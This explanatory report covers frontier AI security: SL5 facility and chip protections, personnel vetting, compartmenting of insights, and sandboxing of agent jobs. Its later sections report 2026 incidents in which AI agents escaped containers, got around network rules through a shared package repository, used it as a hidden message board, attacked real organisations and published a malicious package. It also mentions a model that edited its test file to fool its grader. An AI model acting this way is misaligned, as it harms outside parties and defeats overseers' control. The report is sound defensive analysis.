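Cooling and shielding also conflict. A dense rack needs a lot of coolant, but even small gaps around a coolant pipe or a door can let out radio waves at 10 gigahertz, because they are only 3 centimetres long. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, whether to separate systems by rack, room or building, or how to isolate power, cooling and fire-protection systems that several red zones share.

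Nevo would start with a feasibility study that covers converting existing buildings, followed by small pilot sites that run finished models but do no pretraining. A pilot could test the equipment, train staff and serve as an emergency site for a model found to be dangerous after training. It would protect the model only once the model was moved there, and a thief might have copied a checkpoint from the original cluster before then.

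### Protecting weights from the host machine

Walls do little against an attacker who arrives through software. Each AI chip, or accelerator, sits in a server run by an ordinary processor, the host, which starts jobs and moves data. On a standard machine, whoever controls the host can read the weights on their way to the accelerator. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that protect the weights even then. In outline, the process works like this:

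1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The key never leaves the chip, which can use it to prove its identity.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in control software, carries the manufacturer's signature. It records a fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this fingerprint and sends it to a key server run by the AI company. The server compares it with a list of approved versions. This proof of identity and software is called attestation.
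4. The chip closes part of its memory to the host. Even an administrator with full control of the host can't reopen it.
5. The key server sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read. The encrypted weights pass through the host, and the chip decrypts them inside the closed memory.
6. The chip runs only signed programs and encrypts any protected data before the host can read it.
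7. Chips working together check each other's identity and encrypt everything they exchange.

The order matters. If the chip decrypted the weights before closing its memory, the host could copy them in the meantime.

Step 6 is the hardest because a compromised host can still choose which approved programs to run and in what order. An attacker can use that control to extract data through permitted operations, which is called a composition attack. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising defences. Firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the owner also does not have to trust the host processor. Or programmers could merge many operations into a few larger programs and check that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. The second approach does not require the chip maker's help but makes the software more complicated.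 The draft leaves open whether either approach can support training and interpretability research.

Attestation has the same limit as a signature on a program: approved firmware can still contain a flaw that nobody has found.

### What present chips can do

NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) are the main example in the published research, already offers part of this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused into each GPU and a start-up process that accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Blackwell and Hopper GPUs also need a host processor from Intel or AMD that can create a confidential virtual machine, a protected area of the host that the host's other software cannot read.

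| Protection | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity and signed firmware | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | No | Yes | Required |
| Memory isolation | Depends on the host processor | Depends on the host processor | Controlled by the accelerator |
| Physical attack on the hardware | Outside the vendor's threat model | Outside the vendor's threat model | Must resist it |

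*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their own memory and that Blackwell GPUs do. The researchers could not test this on Blackwell because no cloud provider then offered it in confidential mode.

NVIDIA explains that its attestation service checks evidence from both the GPU and the host processor, after which a company can place a model's decryption keys in the confidential virtual machine. The keys are then on the host's side of the connection, so they rely on the host processor's protection. In the SL5 design, only the accelerator can use the keys, so a failure of that protection would expose much less.

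This protection can fail. SecurityWeek reports that a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, with physical access to servers, extracted secret keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD. An attacker with such keys can also undermine NVIDIA's system and run AI workloads without the protection their owner expects. A key server might then release the weights to a machine that exposes them. According to SC Media, the equipment was cheap and neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

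A hacker who is only online can't carry out the attack, but a dishonest technician could attempt it. Current chips therefore need a guarded building, and confidential computing protects an AI company much less in a data hall whose staff it doesn't trust. The key server should also accept only machines in the company's inventory, so that keys taken from a server elsewhere are not enough to gain access.

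Independent checking is also difficult, so a laboratory that buys the chips has to rely partly on what the manufacturer says about them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's system works because most of its components are closed and the public documents leave many details undefined. The researchers examined the hardware, the start-up process and the paths data takes between processors, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

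NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every data connection across 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting the company's confidential computing. This is an advance for models too large for one server. But encrypting connections is not enough to meet the SL5 draft's requirements, because a rack that encrypts all its traffic may still depend on the host processor for isolation or have no defence against someone who opens a chip.

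### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran identical jobs with the protection on and off, using one server with eight Blackwell GPUs. With the protection on, well-configured inference ran about 1–3% slower and training ran 10–13% slower. They did not test whether the protection was secure.

Encryption hardly slows calculation inside the GPU, but it delays communication, because the host encrypts its commands and the GPUs encrypt the data they exchange. In one test, each command took about 12 microseconds longer with encryption on. Each step of output took 181 commands, and the time per step rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the researchers packaged the whole step as a single command, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. Poor configuration explains much of the 30–40% performance loss that some users see.

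Training is slower because the GPUs constantly exchange updates, and packaging commands does not reduce that traffic. If a large cluster lost the same 10–13%, a 90-day run would take 100 to 103 days. The loss could be quite different, since Asad and Grunseid measured a single server and did not include traffic between servers.

Engineers also lose some tools in confidential mode, which disables detailed performance tracing and restricts precise timers because both could leak information. A laboratory can let engineers tune their code on unprotected machines with worthless weights, then move the finished code to protected machines.

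*AI Security Priorities* notes that most work on confidential computing concerns inference, although training clusters hold equally sensitive checkpoints, data and methods. It also identifies practical obstacles, including the lack of a common attestation format and uncertainty about how to investigate incidents without looking inside the protected area. The invented laboratory could reasonably require confidential computing for Tier 3 inference now and run a trial before requiring it for training.

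### Hardware supply chains

All these protections depend on the chip being what the manufacturer designed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence.

One proposal is for buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Inspectors would also look for counterfeits and signs of tampering, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They would inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards.

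Inspecting a sample of chips works well for finding a fault that every chip shares, but poorly for finding a few altered chips. Suppose a laboratory inspects 300 of 10,000 chips, chosen at random, and inspection always reveals tampering. If *k* chips have been altered, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.97ᵏ. That is 95% for 100 altered chips, 26% for ten and 3% for one, so an attacker who needs only one compromised machine will probably get it past the inspectors.

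The laboratory therefore also has to protect each delivery. Seals and tracked shipments can show whether anyone opened a crate, and the key server can refuse a chip whose identity is not on the manufacturer's list for that order. Nevo wants the US Commerce Department to map the whole supply chain for each component, including shipping routes and where tampering could occur.

Suppliers' staff are a further risk. The draft would require companies to screen outside developers who work on critical components, and to pass the same security requirements down to subcontractors. An AI company may have little power to enforce this, because few companies make advanced AI chips, customers compete for supply, and a buyer can hardly vet every engineer at an overseas factory. The draft allows other safeguards where there are too few suppliers. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with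 some components, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so companies would need other controls to compensate. A guarded building, limits on outgoing data and several independent barriers can contain some of the damage from a bad chip, but they can't make the chip trustworthy.

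A laboratory also has to ask for security features early. Memory isolation and protected key storage are part of the silicon, so engineers must include them before tapeout, when the maker sends the finished design to the factory. After that, a customer can choose only among existing features. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to state their requirements before the chip's basic architecture is settled and to put them in the purchase contract. Several laboratories asking for the same features would have more influence than one.

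### Cost and the 2028/2029 target

The SL5 Task Force aims to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning that SL5 could be activated within six months of a decision to do so. The end of 2028 was 33 months away when the draft appeared. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that SL5 needs at least five years and active government support, which would mean 2031 or later. According to the same paper, private investment should be enough to reach SL4 within two to three years.

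The estimates differ partly because the Task Force is aiming for an option rather than a finished system. Even the option requires the slowest parts, such as buildings and chips, to exist already, because nobody can activate them in six months if work on them has not begun.

Securing the buildings looks achievable for a small site, since the construction methods are old and a pilot needs relatively few racks. Securing a site for training the largest models is much harder. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. Companies have limited reason to pay for this themselves, because much of the benefit of preventing theft by a foreign state goes to the rest of society.

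Chips are the most likely cause of delay. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years. Work that began in mid-2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and mid-2030, and the tamper resistance would still have to be built into a product.

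The same agenda proposes a "secure weight module", a sealed device with no operating system to attack, which would store the weights and run the model through a very narrow interface. Its developers would aim for a performance loss below 10%. The complete module is probably several years away and would handle only inference, leaving training unprotected.

A company could put Blackwell or Rubin chips in a red zone by 2028 and get much of the benefit. Guards and walls would make physical attacks much harder, and confidential computing would hinder an intruder in the host software. The system would still fall short of the draft, because a trusted technician could exploit the chips' physical weaknesses and the host processor would remain a point of failure.

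The invented laboratory should therefore commit first to what it cannot easily add later: the site, the continuous walls, the power equipment, the protected cable routes and the requirements for its next generation of chips. It can reserve floor space and cooling capacity for shielded racks until engineers know how much shielding they need. Its flagship will start pretraining before any of this is ready, so the project needs a recorded exception that lists each missing protection and requires the run to stop if any of them is still missing on the expiry date.

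## Deciding who gets access

Locked rooms and isolated networks do little to stop an employee with a working badge and login, so the laboratory also has to decide who may access each asset, for what work and for how long.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer on the invented laboratory's flagship project finds that the training run became unstable overnight. She wants to examine the checkpoints saved around that time. Her everyday account shows her the run's charts and lets her submit code for review, but it can't open a checkpoint. She has to ask for access:

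1. She fills in a form that states her purpose. It names the last 20 checkpoints, the approved diagnostic program she wants to run on them, the fault she is investigating and the time she needs, which is four hours.
2. The access system checks that she belongs to the project, holds the right staff clearance and is using a company computer with current security settings.
3. The system sends the request to a colleague who understands the work. He sees that two checkpoints, one from each side of the fault, would be enough, and approves only those.
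4. The system issues a temporary credential. It lets her run that program on those two checkpoints from that computer, but not copy them.
5. A log that neither of them can edit records the request, the approval and every command.
6. After four hours the credential stops working on every system. If she needs more time, she has to make a new request.

The core of this procedure comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for temporary access and gives a business reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a similar control for administrators and add that the credential should cover only the task and that the system should remove it automatically.

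Anthropic argued that frontier models needed far stronger protection than other commercial technology. It wanted two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. It pointed out that banks already used two keys for their most secure vaults, and that large technology companies used two-party control against malicious insiders and the most advanced attackers. It thought that even young laboratories without a large company's resources could do the same.

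Limiting how long access lasts helps mainly against stolen passwords. If 200 engineers have permanent access to the checkpoints, a thief with any one of their passwords can get in at any hour. If the engineers instead make a total of 100 requests a week, each for four hours of access, an average of 2.4 accounts have access at any moment.

Requiring a second person to approve access helps protect against insiders. If one employee in 100 is disloyal and the system picks the approver at random, the chance that both the requester and the approver are disloyal is about one in 10,000. The protection is much weaker if the requester can choose a friend as the approver. For this reason, NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approval duty.

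Approvers can also become careless. Reviewing 100 requests a week at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, and a busy approver may start to approve everything. The laboratory can watch for this by counting how many requests approvers refuse or narrow. Granting access should require two people, but one person should be able to cut it off or stop a job, because waiting for a second could be dangerous in an emergency.

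By their own accounts, developers have used parts of this design. Anthropic said in 2023 that it was implementing two-party controls. Its 2024 plans and OpenAI's storage rules from the same year both combined a second approver with access that expires, and OpenAI cut permanent privileges in 2026. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart roughly estimated that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving toward SL3. RAND introduces approval by several people at SL3, so the practice may not have been universal two years after Anthropic proposed it.

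The invented laboratory applies more of the procedure at higher tiers. In Tier 1, project members have permanent access. In Tier 2, only administrators' powers expire. Tier 3 requires a time limit and a second person for any access to weights, and in Tier 4 one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian of the weights.

### Five levels of staff clearance

The custodian comes from the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The draft assigns every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The company reviews each position's level every year.

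| Level | Role | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | More sensitive access than SenL-1 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 | Between 18 and 13 months |
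| SenL-3 | More sensitive access than SenL-2 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | More intensive | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-4 | More sensitive access than SenL-3, but no unescorted entry to red zones | Interviews with the employee and with referees | More intensive | Accept two-party authorisation; give notice of travel | Between 18 and 13 months |
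| SenL-5 | Custodian of the weights | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

A separate framework document defines the roles and checks at the middle levels. The disclosure form is a private-sector version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for people applying for US security clearances. It uses only sources that a private company can legally consult.

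Even at SenL-5, an employee who gets into debt a month after screening could go another year before being screened again. The draft therefore also requires a new screening when monitoring turns up a warning sign or when an employee moves to a more sensitive role.

### Two people in the room

Two-party authorisation controls commands, but it doesn't stop someone from pulling a drive out of a server. The SL5 draft addresses this by requiring two people to be present in a red zone at all times, so that each can see what the other is doing and raise the alarm. Entering without an escort requires SenL-5 clearance, so even a senior engineer at SenL-4 needs a custodian alongside.

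The second person has to understand the work, because a guard who can't tell a replacement network card from a spying device wouldn't stop a technician from installing the device. Good supervision is also expensive. If work continues around the clock, keeping two people in the room takes 336 hours of labour a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays.

For operations on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this rule by splitting a cryptographic key into shares and giving one to each custodian. The key works only when enough custodians combine their shares. This is stronger than an approval button, because an administrator who controls the approval software still lacks the shares needed to use the key.

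### Why knowledge is harder to contain than files

An engineer still remembers what she learned after her credential expires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied this problem in a July 2026 RAND report on "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who steals such methods can use them in every later model.

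Model weights are large, which gives defenders time to notice a theft, but a valuable idea can be very small. Participants in RAND's workshop said that somebody could have leaked the transformer's attention mechanism, on which modern language models rely, in a conversation at a party. RAND's report finds no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend.

It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's earlier report on model weights: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them, attacks specific to AI, human intelligence, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, and supply chains. Thirty-eight come from that report. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, former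 employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets.

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement the protection of weights. They differ mainly in how strictly a company divides its knowledge into compartments, so that a person who knows one part doesn't automatically learn the rest.

The report follows one request through all five levels. One team at an imaginary company has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on another team, which selects training data, needs to know how the saving depends on the data mix.

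| Level | How she gets an answer | What a thief gets by taking over her account |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe | Every team's insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A member of the other compartment writes a summary without the secret details and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but requests to many compartments would raise an alarm |
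| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark and moves between separately encrypted systems | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy to her |
| ISL5 | Two people in a separate building write it, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over on a storage device | The same; reaching the recipe takes a new operation against the other building |

She gets a usable answer at every level, and from ISL2 upwards she gets it without seeing the recipe. The step from ISL1 to ISL2 is therefore well worth taking, since it requires little more than a message between managers. The later steps take much more effort and mainly help against professional spies. They also work only if someone can answer the question without revealing the recipe, which won't always be possible when two techniques depend on each other.

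RAND based the levels on the judgment of 20 experts, only one of whom it lists under AI research. The experts were probably better able to judge how spies work than how much the higher levels would slow a laboratory down.

### Code, documents, chat and conversation

The laboratory can limit each code repository to the project that needs it. The build system can also assemble the secret parts only when a job starts and remove them afterwards, so that fewer complete copies exist. AI coding assistants can undermine both measures. An assistant that searches all the company's code may suggest a secret technique to someone who isn't allowed to open the file it came from, so it should search only code that its user is allowed to read. Assistants can also leak code to outsiders. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, researchers in 2025 used a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract code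 and passwords from private repositories.

Documents need sensitivity labels that software can enforce, for example by blocking the copying of a restricted file to a personal cloud account. Staff should also lock away printouts and clean whiteboards. At ISL4, RAND adds "canary traps", which are slightly different copies of a document for different readers. If a text has ten places where either of two wordings will do, there are 1,024 possible versions, enough to give each reader in a large department a unique copy. The trap fails if the thief paraphrases the text. Changing the wording is safer than changing the numbers, because a colleague might try to use a recipe with altered numbers.

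Chat is often the weakest point because people use it for quick answers. In RAND's example of a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read. The laboratory can tie each channel's membership to the project and ban sensitive work from personal messaging apps. Staff should send a link to a document instead of pasting its contents, so the document's permissions still apply.

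Conversation is the hardest of the four to control. A spy at a conference may ask friendly technical questions, and a researcher used to open discussion may not know which details are secret. RAND recommends training. At ISL4, it also recommends reviewing papers and public posts and holding the most sensitive discussions in soundproof rooms. At ISL5, staff may discuss protected insights only in approved places. For most projects, a short list of what people may and may not discuss outside would probably help more than soundproofing, because staff would not have to guess.

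### Insider-threat programmes

None of these measures stops an employee who is determined to pass on what they legitimately know. An insider-threat programme tries to notice such a person early. The programme in the SL5 draft brings together a team from information security, personnel security, human resources, legal and building security, because each department sees different signs. NIST says there is compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour or conflict with colleagues often comes before some kinds of insider crime. The team can suspend someone's access while it investigates.

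RAND's benchmarks add software that learns each account's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. At ISL4 they also include compulsory holidays for people with high privileges, because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding.

Programmes that flag possibly disloyal employees will mostly flag loyal ones. Suppose two of 1,000 employees are disloyal, and in a year the programme flags 90% of disloyal employees and 1% of loyal ones. It would flag about ten loyal people and two disloyal ones. The laboratory should therefore treat an alert as a reason to ask questions, and keep it from the employee's manager until somebody has checked it. If staff expect an accusation after every odd login, they will also stop reporting their own mistakes.

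### Contractors and outside evaluators

A contractor's access can weaken these rules. In the Mythos Preview case of April 2026, outsiders reportedly needed only a guessed address and one person's contractor access to get in.

Two ordinary controls would have made this harder. RAND's lowest level already requires strong authentication for internal test models that a company hosts on public internet addresses, and forbids making them discoverable by search or scanning. An outsider who guesses the address should then still be unable to use the model. The second control is to limit a contractor's credential to the task in the contract, for the same reasons that apply to employees, so that a credential for labelling data does not give access to an unreleased model.

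The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends clearly scoped rules of use for outsiders who test or evaluate models. The invented laboratory gives each outside evaluator a personal account, a company laptop and an end date for access, and names an employee who is responsible for the work. Contractors can't approve each other's requests. In Tier 4, contractors work under escort, as suppliers do in the SL5 draft.

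Outside evaluators also need some protection from the laboratory. Their findings may delay a profitable release, and the laboratory could withdraw their access when the results look bad. Their contract should specify which security breaches end their access and guarantee that they can finish an agreed test and report its result.

### Can private employers vet like governments?

Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but admit that private vetting is "inherently limited". A company can check court records and call references, but it cannot check an intelligence agency's files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign spy.

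The law can further limit how companies vet applicants. Just Security's article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the rules in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it assesses.

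The government can help with vetting, as the memorandum NSPM-11 allows. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. In newer wording for its draft, the SL5 Task Force describes a formal government partnership as the strongest option and its own five levels as the option that companies can use without one. A secret recommendation would solve the company's problem, but the applicant could lose a job over an error that nobody will show them. An independent official should at least be able to review the file on the applicant's behalf.

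Private vetting won't reliably find a trained spy, and government vetting has the same weakness to a lesser degree. RAND's examples of insiders include two people who passed government checks: Robert Hanssen, who spied for money while working for the FBI, and Ana Montes, who spied out of conviction while working for American military intelligence. The limits of vetting are a reason to rely more on time limits, second approvers and compartments, which restrict what a person can take even if the vetting was wrong.

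### Screening and nationality

Strict vetting can easily become a ban on foreigners. That would be unfair to loyal employees and would seriously harm American AI companies. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

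Just Security argues that companies should judge people by their contacts and conduct. American rules on defence exports already permit certain transfers on this basis, if the employer has screened staff for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties there. The depth of the check would depend on the job. Most employees would need only a check of their status and of official lists. People who test unreleased models would also need a review of their contacts, and the few who can move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny.

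Testing applicants' foreign contacts is much better than banning people from certain countries, but it will still mostly affect people from those countries. An engineer with parents in Shanghai, for example, will travel to China and phone people there for ordinary reasons. The laboratory can reduce the unfairness by asking whether a contact creates a specific pressure, such as a debt or a threat to a relative, and by recording the reason for each refusal so that someone can check for a pattern.

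The company must follow export rules when deciding who gets access. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to that person's country, and American policy is to deny Chinese nationals licences for defence-related technical data. Just Security would keep such employees out of the few evaluations meant to draw out weapons-related answers and let them do other work. RAND's ISL5 is much stricter, reserving its most protected insights for people cleared by a single country. A company that applied ISL5 broadly would lose many of its best researchers, which is a strong reason to apply it to as few insights as possible.

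### Slower research and hidden safety problems

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that hurt productivity. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it reduced productivity, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the loss. That depends on the project. Waiting a day for a summary is reasonable if it protects a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but not if it protects a trick that other laboratories will publish next month. Compartments also need a review date, just as credentials need an expiry time, because insights lose value over time.

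A more serious objection is that compartments can hide dangers from the people who would recognise them. Suppose the team training the cyber-capable model finds that the model has learned to fool its grader. The flagship team uses a similar grader but can't read the other team's reports, so it repeats the mistake with a more powerful model. A safety researcher who could have connected the two problems never hears about either. Managers could also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result.

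The method in RAND's example can solve part of this, because a team can usually describe a failure without revealing its training recipe. "The model edited the test file to get a better score" is enough to warn the other team. The invented laboratory requires such warnings and sends them to every Tier 4 project within a day. It also protects employees who report safety problems, and exempts such reports to the board or a regulator from its confidentiality agreements. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, but mentions only security concerns.

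Warnings cover only the failures a team has recognised. Someone has to look across projects to find the rest, but a safety team that can read everything would be a spy's best target in the company. ISL5 would also forbid such a team for the most sensitive compartments, because nobody may work in more than one of them. The laboratory instead places a safety researcher in each compartment, with full access to that project alone. These researchers report to one safety lead outside the projects, who sees their descriptions of failures but not the recipes and can ask for a joint investigation when two descriptions look alike.

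## Isolating training jobs, evaluations and code written by models

Clearances, time limits and second approvers restrict people but do little to restrict a model that writes and runs its own code, because nobody approves each command before it runs. The laboratory therefore has to confine the whole job so that even hostile code can reach only what the task requires.

### Why evaluations need a high tier

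The risk in an evaluation comes from the agent, a model that works through a task by itself with tools such as a command line or a browser. A hacking test can therefore be risky even though the target company is fictional, the secret that the model has to find is a random string, and there is no customer data nearby. Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that such a test may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

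The agent often uses the company's most capable model, with some of its safeguards switched off. OpenAI's July 2026 incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its products or the monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its training runs. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

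Hacking tests also reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. Companies run these tests many thousands of times. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is 63%.

Outside contractors add to the risk because the developer doesn't control their machines. Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several developers, usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. This leaves little time to inspect the environment.

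Training jobs need confinement too. OpenAI traces the first signs of trouble to ordinary training tasks in May that had nothing to do with hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents it couldn't open, so it looked for another way to reach them and tried to break into an internal server. Four days later, an agent in another training run left a note on the same server asking for a missing file.

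### Containers, micro virtual machines and separate machines

A laboratory can confine a job to a container, a virtual machine or a dedicated computer. These methods differ mainly in what the job still shares with other jobs.

| Method | Shared with neighbouring jobs | What an attacker needs to get out | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The operating system's kernel, the hardware and usually the network | A flaw in the kernel or a careless setting | Very low; one machine can hold hundreds |
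| Micro virtual machine | The hypervisor, the hardware and usually the network | A flaw in the hypervisor or the processor | Low; one machine can hold dozens or more |
| Separate physical machine | The network, the management system and any common services | A flaw in one of those systems | High; one job per machine, with a wipe between jobs |

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and all the containers on a machine share it. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a smaller program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among them. A micro virtual machine leaves out most of the simulated devices of an ordinary one, so it starts quickly and has less code for an attacker to exploit.

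In OpenAI's incident, agents escaped a container on 19 July and took control of the host machine by exploiting a publicly known flaw in the kernel version it was running. OpenAI has since required micro virtual machines for code from high-risk or untrusted models.

A virtual machine alone is not enough either. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network rules still blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around the rules through the package server. The network rules must therefore run outside the virtual machine, where an agent that controls the machine can't change them.

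Giving every attempt its own physical machine would remove the shared kernel and hypervisor, but it would be expensive. Suppose a contractor has 72 hours to run 3,000 attempts that take ten hours each. One machine can finish only seven, so the contractor needs 429 machines. With 50 micro virtual machines on each computer, the contractor needs nine. A good compromise for dangerous work is to run each attempt in its own micro virtual machine, on computers that the laboratory reserves for that one evaluation. An agent that defeats the hypervisor then finds only other attempts at the same test, and not the flagship's training run.

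### How a shared service joins separate sandboxes

OpenAI gave each run its own container and blocked most runs from contacting the internet directly. But agents often need to install software, so the company let them use an internal package repository, a server that fetches software packages from public sources and stores copies. The repository was a commercial product called Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. Many jobs used the same login for it. OpenAI's account shows four ways in which this one server connected jobs that were supposed to be separate:

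- Agents could leave files there for one another. The repository became a message board, although most of these agents had no permission to communicate.
- The repository could reach the internet. Flaws in its software let agents send requests through it.
- Files outlasted the sandboxes that produced them. On 19 July, agents using a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.
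- Other jobs trusted its contents. Agents replaced a stored copy of a trusted program with their own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it.

METR (2026), which investigated the incident independently with the research organisation Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the message board. According to Redwood Research, there were more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

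OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs in early July and rebuilt the repository, which wiped the message board. By 8 July, agents had created another by writing messages in folder names. Blocking one way of writing messages achieved little because jobs could still create things other jobs could see.

For every shared service, including logging systems, graders and servers that look up network addresses, a laboratory needs to know whether one job can read what another has written, whether the service can reach places the job can't, and what remains after the job ends. The safest way to supply packages is to copy everything the task needs into the sandbox before the run and provide no repository. The agent then can't install a package that nobody foresaw, so some attempts will fail only because a package is missing.

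Internet access also lets agents use public websites as a shared service. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents, including one running on a different developer's model, found and used them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. OpenAI (2026) reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

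### The incidents of 2026

The table lists the OpenAI incident alongside the others that became public in the same summer. Its facts come from the developers, AISI and Irregular.

| Incident | Who ran the environment | Boundary that was missing or failed | How long it went unnoticed | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Flaws in a shared package repository gave agents a way to the internet | 11 days from the renewed internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July; some staff had seen earlier signs in May | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud platform Modal, a user of an unnamed service, and OpenAI's own research systems |
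| Anthropic's first three cases | Irregular | Internet access was open by mistake | Up to about three months, from April to 24 July | Three organisations, and the owners of other computers that ran a malicious package |
| Anthropic's fourth case | Irregular | The same mistake | About seven months, from January to August | Outside organisations that Anthropic has not named |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | Irregular | The same mistake | Irregular gives no dates | A real website with the same name as the fictional target |
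| UK AI Security Institute | AISI | None failed; AISI had allowed internet access without specific limits on its use | Up to three days, from 25 to 28 July | An open-source project's maintainer and other GitHub users; AISI found no resulting harm |

Agents looking for the answers to their test ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

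Anthropic's first three cases each involved a different model. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. An unnamed research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

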